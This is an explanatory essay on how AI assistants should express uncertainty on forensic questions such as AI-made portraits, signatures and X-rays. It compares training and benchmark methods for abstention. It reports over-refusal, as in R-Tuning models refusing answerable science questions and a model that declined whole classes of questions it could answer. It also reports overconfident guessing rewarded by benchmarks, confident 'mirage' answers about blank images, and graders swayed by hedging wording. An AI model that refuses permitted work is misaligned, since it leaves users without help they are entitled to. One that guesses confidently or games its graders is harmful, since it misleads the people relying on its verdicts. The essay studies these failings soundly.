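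> I can't tell you whether this X-ray is normal. The photo cuts off the bottom of the right lung, and I have no measured error rate for chest X-rays. I won't comment on the part I can see, because "nothing stands out" could sound like an all-clear, and I might have missed something. The clinic should be able to get you a radiologist's report if you ask. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, you need urgent care now, without waiting for the report.

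In the other two cases the assistant could safely describe what it saw, because the user can check a warped sign or an open loop. Although "I see no mass" is also worded as a description, a patient can't check it, and it has the same effect as telling them "you're fine". The assistant can safely say that part of the lung is missing from the image, because anyone can see where the picture ends.

### A reply with a qualified opinion

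Caution can also be the mistake. Suppose someone on a dating site sends a portrait of a match and asks GPT-5.6 Sol whether it is AI-made. "As an AI, I can't determine whether images are AI-generated" would be a needless refusal, since this model did well on portraits in July 2026. If its developer had supplied it with those results, it could reply:

> It's probably AI-made, though I can't be certain. In a July 2026 test on portraits, I wrongly flagged 1 of 66 real photos and missed 17 of 132 AI-made ones. The test was small and used older image generators, so I may do worse on this picture. The skin looks very even, but a beauty filter can do that too. A live video call would be a more reliable check than my judgment, and I'd strongly recommend having one before you send any money.

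The reply now gives an opinion instead of "I can't tell" and states the opinion's limit in the same sentence. It bases the opinion on the test result because the visual reasons the models gave in that test were poor guides to whether they were right. Sol's "AI" verdicts are right often enough to justify "probably" but not "certainly". If one in four such profile pictures is AI-made, about 95 percent of those verdicts are right, or about 81 percent if Sol's false alarm rate is as high as the small test allows.

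An assistant is unlikely to use such wording unprompted, since the models in the portrait test expressed almost no doubt in their reasons. The user can also find out easily, and a wrong opinion would do the match little harm beyond prompting a request for a video call. If the user planned to publish the match's name as a fraudster, the same 81 to 95 percent would not be enough.

### Phrases from forensic reports

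The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) recommends that forensic laboratories express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. According to *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (2016), its guideline also lets an institute translate these ratios into a fixed scale of phrases that everyone there should use. In the guideline's example scale, "weak support" means a ratio of 2 to 10, "moderate support" 10 to 100, and "strong support" 1,000 to 10,000.

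In *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) use a shoe print to explain the purpose of evaluative reporting to lawyers. An examiner might write that the print "could have come from" the suspect's shoe, but that may be true of thousands of shoes. The examiner could instead name both explanations, writing that the findings strongly support the view that the suspect's shoe made the print rather than an unknown shoe, and define "strongly support". Champod and colleagues note that ambiguous wording has contributed to miscarriages of justice.

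When the handwriting examiners in the FBI-funded study concluded "definitely the same writer", the likelihood ratio was about 17 to 1, which is only moderate support on ENFSI's scale.

Ordinary readers don't know the scale that defines terms like "weak support" and "strong support". In mock-trial experiments that the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues published in 2013, people who read that expert evidence weakly supported guilt tended to become less convinced of guilt, when they should have become slightly more convinced. Readers may make the opposite mistake with "strong support" and take it to mean that the explanation is probably true, regardless of how likely it was before the evidence.

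Everyday phrases are no more precise. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI answer 84 percent of the time when it opened with "it's most likely", the same rate as for "I am sure". The rate was 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure" and 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A model that switches from "pretty sure" to "most likely" for variety may change how often users rely on its answers.

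An assistant with no measured error rate for signatures has no likelihood ratio to put into words, so "moderate support" would be a guess, but a reader who knows the scale would assume it was based on data. Percentages have the same problem. Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* offers "I am 60% confident that…" as a possible hedge and advises developers to test such wording with their own users. They should also test whether the percentage is calibrated on the material in question. Where test results exist, a count such as "1 of 66 real photos" is clearer than any phrase, because it shows both the error rate and how small the test was.

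### "Just give me your best guess"

Many users won't accept a first refusal. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users pushed back more after a refusal, especially when they were looking for information. In those information-seeking conversations, the ratio of users who disputed an answer to users who accepted it was 2.9 times as high when the answer contained a refusal. These are correlations, and people may push back because the refusal was unjustified. An assistant should therefore check whether its refusal was justified.

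Asking again adds no evidence about the signature, so an assistant has no better grounds for a verdict on the third request than on the first. New information could justify another look, such as five more genuine signatures, the original photo file or the name of the account that posted it. A change in what depends on the answer could also justify one, for example if the two signatures turn out to be props for a play.

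A guess is fine when a mistake would cost little and would fall on the person asking. Someone who wants to know whether a funny picture of a parrot is AI-made can have an answer at once:

> My guess is AI, because the feet seem to merge with the branch. I haven't looked for the source, so I wouldn't rely on that guess.

For the will, the assistant should hold its position, but repeating the first reply would be pointless. It can say what is wrong with a guess and offer something it can do:

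> I don't know whether my guess would be better than tossing a coin, and it could turn your family against someone who did nothing wrong. If you can find more of her signatures, I'll help you put them in date order and write questions for an examiner.

Labelling an answer as a guess does little to protect a user who will never learn whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that, in one condition, always argued for the wrong answer. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to resist this chatbot, and it persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48 percent of the time. A family that never hires an examiner also gets no feedback, though the figures may not carry over directly to hedged guesses,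 because the chatbot was arguing a case.

The patient with the X-ray may want to know whether to worry. The assistant can help with that without guessing about the image, by asking about symptoms and explaining which ones need care today. A teacher who says "I'm only curious" about a named student's essay is harder to help. The assistant can't know whether the teacher will later use its answer when marking the essay, and a wrong guess would then hurt the student. It can still suggest that the teacher ask the student to talk through the essay and show some drafts.

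## Training a model to decline the right questions

The right reply to a forensic question depends on which model is answering, so a list of forbidden topics, such as AI-made portraits, signatures and X-rays, could prevent unsupported verdicts from one model but block correct ones from another. In June 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged portraits far better than Claude Opus 4.8, so a ban that suited Opus would have made Sonnet refuse questions it usually got right. Lists also go out of date. A ban on judging AI prose that suited GPT-4o in 2024 would block mostly correct verdicts from the best models of late 2026.

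Alternatively, the developer can first test the model on items with known answers. The developer then trains it on replies that give a verdict where it did well and, where it did badly, admit that it can't tell.

### Labels from right and wrong answers

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once. They then labelled each question with its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had got it right and "I am unsure" if it had not, and trained the model on these labels.

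Zhang and colleagues tested three small open models on questions that have no answer, for example because they contain a false premise. After being trained to decline questions, the models refused 87 to 99 percent of these, compared with 1 to 35 percent after ordinary training on the same data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusing is a skill that carries over to new tasks.

Later results were less encouraging. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge questions with several methods, including R-Tuning and their own method, KARL. They then tested it on similar questions and on multiple-choice science questions:

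| Method | General knowledge: right | Declined | Wrong | Science: right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 38.7 percent | 6.0 percent | 55.3 percent | 81.7 percent | 0.3 percent |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 percent | 56.8 percent | 18.4 percent | 10.3 percent | 87.8 percent |
| Fixed reward for declining | 34.9 percent | 53.6 percent | 11.5 percent | 71.9 percent | 18.1 percent |
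| KARL | 42.7 percent | 40.6 percent | 16.7 percent | 80.0 percent | 9.1 percent |

R-Tuning cut wrong answers on general knowledge questions by two thirds, but the model also began refusing science questions it had answered correctly before. At least 69 percent of all the science questions changed from a right answer to a refusal. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, cites evidence that training only a small set of added weights reduces this kind of over-refusal.

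The last two rows of the table cover reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The fixed reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In theory, the model should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. But early in training, its attempts at many questions are all either wrong or refusals. Refusals score higher, so they become more common, and the model can get stuck. In one of Gao and colleagues' runs, the model soon declined everything, so all its attempts got the same score and it stopped learning.

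KARL avoids this by checking what the model can do as training goes on. If at least one attempt at a question is right, declining gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. If every attempt fails, declining earns a full point. In the first stage, half the questions use a plain reward for right answers instead of this rule, so that the model keeps trying to answer. With only the plain reward in that stage, the model stopped declining and never started again.

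Other methods adjust the reward in similar ways. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, estimated the model's confidence from its repeated attempts and set the reward for declining accordingly. Their method beat a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets without reducing accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

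### Why a yes-or-no verdict needs a different label

A right answer to a general knowledge question is some evidence that the model knows the subject, because many wrong answers were possible. But a model can answer a yes-or-no question such as "Is this bone broken?" correctly half the time by guessing at random. If it guesses eight times, it has a 99.6 percent chance of being right at least once, so KARL's rule would almost always penalize it for declining.

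R-Tuning has a different problem when used on a model that leans towards one answer. In the Turkish study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported fractures in most bones, broken or healthy. Of the bones it reported as fractured, R-Tuning would label the broken ones "sure" and the healthy ones "unsure". To apply these labels to a new X-ray, the model would have to distinguish broken bones from healthy ones, the skill it lacks.

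For forensic questions, it therefore makes more sense to measure skill over many similar items and give the whole group one label. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the target reply for every X-ray of an arm or leg would be that it can't tell reliably. The target can also depend on the verdict. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-made portrait in its test but flagged many real photos, so it could learn to answer "real" without a warning and "AI" with one.

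The developer still has to decide how broad each group should be. A group of all photos would hide the difference in the model's accuracy between sharp and compressed ones. A narrow group has few test items, and a model that makes no mistakes on 50 items could still have a true error rate of about 6 percent.

### Training on missing and mismatched images

A developer doesn't need to measure a model's skill to know that it can't read an X-ray it never received. Ahmed and colleagues, who traced mirages to ordinary training, designed a two-stage method for this case called TIDE (October 2026).

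The first stage teaches the model to match questions with images. Each question comes with five candidates, only one of which is the right image. The model gives each candidate a similarity score s, and training reduces this loss:

loss = −log [exp(s₀ / 0.2) / Σ exp(sₖ / 0.2)]

Here s₀ is the score of the right image and the sum covers all five. A model that ignored the images would give all five the same score, and its loss would stay at log 5, or about 1.61. A model can get below that only by scoring the right image above the others. This stage uses no answers and changes only the part of the model that passes image information to the language model. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model which ignores images can't be optimal under a related contrast based on answer probabilities, but the proof doesn't cover the version they used in training.

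The second stage teaches the model what to reply. It shows each of 3,000 questions four times:

- with the right image, where the target is the correct answer
- with a black image, where the target is to say that the image is blank
- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray, where the target is to say that it doesn't show what the question asks about
- with an image of a different kind, where the target is the same as for the other wrong image

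The researchers trained ten open models in 15 runs, repeating some models with different random seeds. On 1,000 new questions, training reduced the share of blank or wrong images that produced a mirage from 45.0–88.2 percent to 2.9–18.1 percent. GPT-5.5 scored the replies and probably counted too many mirages, based on a comparison with human labels.

The remaining mirages mostly involved wrong images of the right kind. These are the averages for four runs of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

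| Image shown | Mirages before training | Mirages after training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 73.9 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Image of a different kind | 23.7 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Wrong image of the same kind | 37.5 percent | 24.4 percent |

A patient who uploads last year's X-ray by mistake could therefore still get a confident answer about this year's injury.

The training also increased refusals on valid images. In the four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random seed, the model declined between 3.5 and 25.0 percent of valid images. One run of InternVL3-8B declined 44.3 percent. If 10 of 1,000 uploads were blank and another 10 were wrong, TIDE would prevent about seven mirages and add about 120 refusals on valid images, based on the Qwen averages. A developer can reduce the refusals after training by making the model less likely to begin a reply with a refusal. In one run,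 this cut refusals from 29.2 to 10.0 percent, with a mirage rate of 10.3 percent.

To learn when to decline, the model had to see the same question with an image that supported an answer and with images that did not. Training on all four versions of each question cut the mirage rate from 44.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Examples of refusals alone were not enough. In one comparison, training that paired the right image with unanswerable questions, and used the same refusal sentence as the target, raised the rate to 77.3 percent. Training only on valid images raised it to 96.4 percent. Wrong images picked at random worked about as well as carefully chosen ones.

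On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a separate program that checks whether the image fits the question matched TIDE's mirage rate. However, the model then answered only 38 percent of valid questions correctly, compared with 45 percent after TIDE. Unlike training, the program could only discard answers, not improve them.

TIDE trains a model to give the correct answer for every valid image, whether or not the model can work it out, so it doesn't teach the model to decline when it has the right image but lacks the skill to read it. After training, the four Qwen runs still answered only 46 to 53 percent of the valid questions correctly. A model that reads fractures as badly as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could learn to reject a black image and still report fractures in healthy arms. The test also counts every refusal on a valid image as a mistake, even if the model would otherwise have answered incorrectly, so some of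 those refusals may have been useful.

Models trained with TIDE declined more often as the researchers blurred a valid image, although none of the four kinds of training example was deliberately blurred. In one run, the refusal rate rose from 22 to 75 percent. Refusing is right if the question is about a thin fracture that the blur hides, but needless if the question is only which bone the X-ray shows.

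### Steering a model towards declining

Developers can also make a model decline more often without retraining it. In *Dr. No* (November 2026), Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues did this by changing a model's internal activations as it processed the question. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks these activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

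The researchers gave an open model, LLaVA 1.6, multiple-choice questions about images, with "Unanswerable" as one option. Some questions came with the wrong image, asked about an object that was not there, contained a false premise or lacked the right option. Among the questions that the model handled correctly, the researchers looked for features that were more active when it declined and features that were more active when it answered. For each new question, they then strengthened three features of the declining kind and weakened three of the answering kind:

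new activations = old activations + g × α × (declining direction − answering direction)

Here α sets the strength of the change. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the declining features are already active, which is meant to keep the model from declining questions it can answer.

On one benchmark, steering raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined from 33.2 to 50.3 percent, but lowered the share of answerable questions it got right from 37.5 to 31.5 percent. Instructing the model to abstain was far less selective. It then declined 93.8 percent of the unanswerable questions but got only 6.1 percent of the answerable ones right. Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they make up 100 of 1,000 questions, steering produces about 17 more correct refusals and 54 fewer right answers.

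Steering reduced accuracy less when the researchers gave another model, Qwen3.5-2B, maths problems in text form. The share of unanswerable problems it declined rose from 71.0 to 88.2 percent, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by about two points. But steering worked poorly when the image and question were fine and the right option was missing. Rejecting low-probability answers worked better there. Steering also didn't help on questions that required combining facts from several passages. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal covers every reason to decline. They took their features from questions with missing or conflicting evidence, so the results don't show that steering would stop a model from misreading a clear X-ray.

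Retraining increases refusals more than steering does, but the replies can be muddled. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared the two on three open models, using questions that the images could not answer. Steering added between 1 and 15 percentage points to the refusal rate. Two training methods raised it from 14–35 percent to 84–95 percent, but in some tests up to a third of the replies combined a refusal with an attempt to answer. The chest X-ray reply that began "I'm not a doctor" and then called the lungs clear had the same fault. None of the retrained models refused to describe an image, but that is an easy request, so it is weak evidence that they would still answer harder questions within their ability.

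*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses training examples in which the model must first decline, then name or ask for the missing information. This is close to the order recommended for a forensic reply, although the method deals with missing information, not a lack of skill.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model trained only to answer or decline has a fixed threshold built in, but the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Developers can instead train the model to state an honest probability and decide later how high it must be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with this reward:

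reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right about a certain kind of portrait 60 percent of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60 percent | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90 percent | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100 percent | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

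Claiming 90 percent earns slightly more when the model is right, but it loses much more when the model is wrong. For any true chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the model states its confidence honestly. The first term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence, as it could if the reward measured calibration alone. An ordinary reward for right answers would average 0.6 whatever confidence the model stated, so it wouldn't discourage overconfidence.

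Damani and colleagues tested the reward on questions about sets of paragraphs, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer. With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63.0 percent of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new reward, it was right 62.1 percent of the time and the gap was 3 points. On six other datasets, the new reward reduced the gap from 46 points to 21, so a stated confidence of 80 percent could still mean an accuracy of about 60 percent. The confidence can also be wrong if users send a different mix of real and fake items from the one in training. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

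Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model will decline when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed stable as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but the models still failed to abstain when they should have. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told 11 leading models the exact penalty and asked them to maximise their expected score, and the models almost never declined. Having a separate program compare the stated confidence with the threshold may therefore be safer. At a threshold of 75 percent, for example, the program would hold back a verdict on the portraits above.

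### Graders that respond to the wording

Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores its replies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the right answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent. Training with such a reward model would discourage a model from admitting doubt, even when the doubt was justified.

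Other graders reward hedging. For *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues edited 96 answers to questions about images, changing phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and adding openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". The claims stayed the same, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and a Gemini model all scored the edited versions higher on average. In a larger dataset, the replies that AI graders preferred contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the ones they rejected. A model trained on those preferences hedged 2.3 times as often as before.

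The results may differ because the graders had different tasks. The reward models compared answers to text questions, such as maths problems, while Liang and colleagues' graders checked answers about images for invented details. "Appears to be" is also a much weaker hedge than "I'm not entirely sure". In both cases, though, the wording changed the score even though the content stayed the same. A model trained this way could learn to write "the signature appears to be forged" as a matter of style, without becoming any less likely to accuse someone wrongly.

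Users also learn little from the hedges in current answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Wrong answers were therefore only about 2.2 times as likely to be hedged as right ones, and about three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the direction that corresponded to hedging from each reward model's activations. The reward models then tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they got wrong and plain answers on questions they got right. Forensic training can avoid much of the problem if the developer knows where each item came from. Damani and colleagues' reward depends only on the known answer and the stated number, so phrases such as "appears to be" can't raise the reward.

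### Relabelling for each new version

Labels based on measured competence apply only to the model that the developer tested. A new version needs new tests and labels, or it may decline questions it can now answer and answer others that it has become worse at. The developer also needs separate items for training and for checking the result, because a model can memorise the ones it was trained on. Getting both sets is difficult for handwriting, because samples with a confirmed writer take work to collect.

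Further training can also erode a model's ability to abstain, according to findings cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). A change to the model's instructions can have the same effect. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers tested the model without that instruction, it didn't decline any unanswerable questions. They recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives an assistant. Suresh and colleagues found that moving a refusal instruction from before the question to after it made the models switch between answering and refusing on 14 to 24 percent of the items.

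Labels can go out of date even if the model and its instructions stay the same. If newer image generators make more convincing faces than the faces in the July 2026 portrait test, a model could keep giving verdicts that are no longer accurate. A developer would therefore need to repeat the measurements whenever a widely used image generator changes, as well as when releasing a new model.

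## Testing whether an assistant knows its limits

A developer who retests every new version still has to decide how to score a reply that gives no verdict. Most tests count it as wrong. Suppose two assistants judge the same 100 photos, half of them AI-made. Assistant A gives a verdict on every photo, while assistant B declines half of them:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 45 |
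| Wrong | 30 | 5 |
| No verdict | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 70 percent | 45 percent |
| Score with one point off per error | 40 | 40 |
| Score with three points off per error | −20 | 30 |

Assistant A scores much higher than B on accuracy. The two tie if an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, and B scores higher if an error loses more. If each error loses three points, A would have scored higher by declining every photo.

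B's low accuracy could mean that it is bad at judging photos or that it is just careful. The tester can find out which by making B give a verdict on the 50 photos it declined. If it gets 25 right, its total is 70, so the two assistants are equally skilled and B is the better judge of when to answer. Tossing a coin would also have got about 25 right, so users lost nothing when B declined. If B gets 45 of the 50 right, it is much more skilled than A but far too cautious.

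### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because the main tests reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Developers who select models by these scores will therefore tend to select models that guess. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader whose instructions could still lead it to score an admission of ignorance below an otherwise fair answer with factual errors.

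Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a test has to take off t / (1 − t) points per error, which is the earlier answering threshold turned round. For 75 percent the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

The published version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes a real case much like that of A and B. The researchers gave 4,326 short factual questions to two OpenAI models, first without mentioning how they would score the answers and then with an instruction to make a best guess:

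| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0 percent | 20.8 percent | 63.2 percent |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6 percent | 76.8 percent | 2.6 percent |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8 percent | 76.7 percent | 1.5 percent |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 percent | 79.3 percent | 0.4 percent |

When the models could decline to answer, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini but made nearly four times as many errors. When both had to guess, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate. Fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so declining had usually been the better choice. The incentive to guess is stronger on forensic questions, because a blind guess at "real or fake?" is right half the time if the test has equal numbers of each.

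The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed. This cut the accuracy of all four, with Gemini falling from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard improved all four scores. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than declining every question.

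Stating the penalty for a wrong answer shows whether a model can adjust its caution when told to. But real users rarely mention penalties, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A forensic test should also include questions without a stated penalty, to test whether the model is more careful about a student's essay than about a funny picture of a parrot. It should score wrong accusations and wrong clearances separately.

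### Error rates and needless refusals

A single penalty gives one score, but users differ in how serious an error is for them. A tester can instead ask for a verdict and a confidence on every item, rank the verdicts from most to least confident, and plot the error rate against the share of items answered. If B's 50 answers were the ones it was most confident about, its error rate would be 30 percent with every photo answered and 10 percent with half answered. An assistant whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy would stay at about 30 percent however few photos it answered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) discusses this trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors, using its usual name, selective prediction.

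The curve shows how the model could perform if someone set a threshold for when it answers. A model with an excellent curve can still answer every question by default, so the tester also needs to mark the point on the curve that matches its default behavior.

Any assistant can reduce its errors to zero by declining everything, so a test also has to measure false abstention, or how often the assistant withholds a verdict it could have given reliably. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions let the model choose "I abstain from answering". The last column here is an estimate worked out from the published scores:

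| Model | Declined, right answer listed | Declined, right answer removed | Right when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 percent | 74.1 percent | about 92 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 percent | 46.9 percent | about 70 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 percent | 10.3 percent | about 59 percent |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 percent | 2.1 percent | about 58 percent |

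Astra declined to answer nearly as often when the right answer was present as when it was missing. It would have looked by far the best if the test had contained only questions without a right answer. Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised the rate of declining by only 5 percentage points on average.

Wilcox and colleagues count every refusal in the first column as a false abstention. That seems too strict, because a model that can't answer a question reliably is right to decline it, even if the answer is on the list. When Astra answered, it was nearly always right, which suggests that it declined the questions it was less likely to get right. It may still have been too cautious. Sol answered almost everything and got about 58 percent of all the questions right, while Astra got only about 34 percent right. If Astra can answer at least as many questions correctly as Sol,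 it declined roughly a quarter of all the questions when it could have answered them correctly. The test could have settled this by making Astra answer every question, but it didn't. Another limitation is that AI models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

The same trade-off appears with images. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) counted low stated confidence as declining to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 53 percent of unanswerable questions correctly on its own and 91 percent as part of a chain of AI agents, but in the chain its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66 to 46 percent.

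### Whether "inconclusive" is right, wrong or neither

Forensic scientists have argued about the same scoring problem for years. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, objected that error-rate studies either left out inconclusive answers or counted them as correct. They argued that "inconclusive" is correct only when the evidence is insufficient for a conclusion, and that a definite answer on such evidence is also an error. They added that examiners may choose "inconclusive" more often in a study than in casework, which would make their error rates look too low.

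Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou (2021) replied in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle* that an inconclusive answer can't be an error. Two fingerprints either come from the same finger or they don't, and an examiner who takes no position on that can't be wrong about it. Swofford and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. They judge an inconclusive answer as appropriate or inappropriate, depending on whether the examiner followed the method, rather than as correct or incorrect. They treat how well the method distinguishes matches from non-matches as a separate question.

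The choice matters a great deal for an assistant that often declines. These are the error rates for assistants A and B, and for one that declines everything:

| Treatment of "no verdict" | Assistant A | Assistant B | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as right | 30 percent | 5 percent | 0 percent |
| Left out | 30 percent | 10 percent | No verdicts to score |
| Counted as wrong | 30 percent | 55 percent | 100 percent |

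NewsGuard's test of fake videos used the rule in the last row, which is reasonable for measuring how often users learn that a video is fake.

Leaving refusals out seems best for measuring verdicts, as long as the tester also reports how many there were. The tester then needs a separate score for whether each refusal was appropriate. Dror and Scurich's approach to this is easier to apply to a model than to a person, because human examiners find it hard to agree on which prints are insufficient. With a model, a tester can remove the evidence from a question and know for certain that what remains is insufficient, or make the model give hundreds of verdicts to find out which kinds of item it judges badly.

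### AbstentionBench and its successors

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog but doesn't mention the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. Other questions contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer.

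The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model held back from answering. Results ranged from near perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to near zero on a medical set called MediQ. Larger Llama models did barely better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning scored 24 percent lower on average than the models they came from. They often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but left it out of their final answers.

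These scores are an imperfect guide to forensic questions. The benchmark counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or caveats, so "probably AI-made, though I can't be certain" could count the same as giving no verdict. A small AI model labeled the replies, and it was right on 88 percent of a sample that people checked. If it mislabeled answers and abstentions at the same rate, a model that never abstained would still score about 12 percent.

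The leading models in that test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on some of the benchmark's questions. Before any extra training, the models handled 47 to 54 percent of the unanswerable questions correctly and declined almost none of the answerable ones. When the middle-sized model's reasoning identified a missing fact, the model still invented an answer more than 40 percent of the time.

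Li and Gu then trained that model for ten steps on a single question about the price of a payphone call, with the starting rate left out. Its score on unanswerable questions rose from 47 to 86 percent, while false abstention rose from zero to 3.2 percent. It also improved on history and graduate-level science, so the gains extended beyond questions like the one used in training. But if training on one arithmetic question can change the score this much, a high score mainly shows that a model will point out missing information, and the model may still fail to recognize how poorly it reads X-rays.

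Newer benchmarks more often report both errors. *DeclineCraft* (2026) sets the share of unanswerable questions that a model correctly declined beside the share of answerable ones that it attempted:

| Model and setting | Unanswerable, correctly declined | Answerable, attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no documents | 45.0 percent | 69.9 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, no documents | 6.7 percent | 95.9 percent |
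| Gemini 3 Flash, no documents | 3.7 percent | 97.6 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one document search | 71.3 percent | 95.1 percent |

Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer almost everything, in line with the AbstentionBench result. Searching documents made Gemini 3 Flash much better at declining, with hardly any loss of useful answers. A test without search may therefore badly underestimate an assistant that can search.

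Test results also depend on whether the assistant is offered the option of saying it can't answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested AI agents on data analysis questions after removing the data. Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the expected answer 85 percent of the time. When the researchers added an option stating that the data were insufficient, that rate fell to 37 percent, and the model chose the new option 59 percent of the time. It never chose that option when the data were available. This is a good result, but someone who asks an assistant "is this real?" doesn't offer it such an option.

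Image benchmarks have the same scoring problem. *VB* (2026), which tests whether models can tell what is visible in a picture, gives partial credit for declining to answer. GPT-5 declined 78 of 300 items and scored 0.625 overall, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 14 and scored 0.727. These scores mix skill with caution, and a different amount of partial credit could change the ranking.

### How a blank image changes refusals

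A model may decline more often for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (September 2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a plain white picture to written requests that never mentioned an image. They used 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 model settings.

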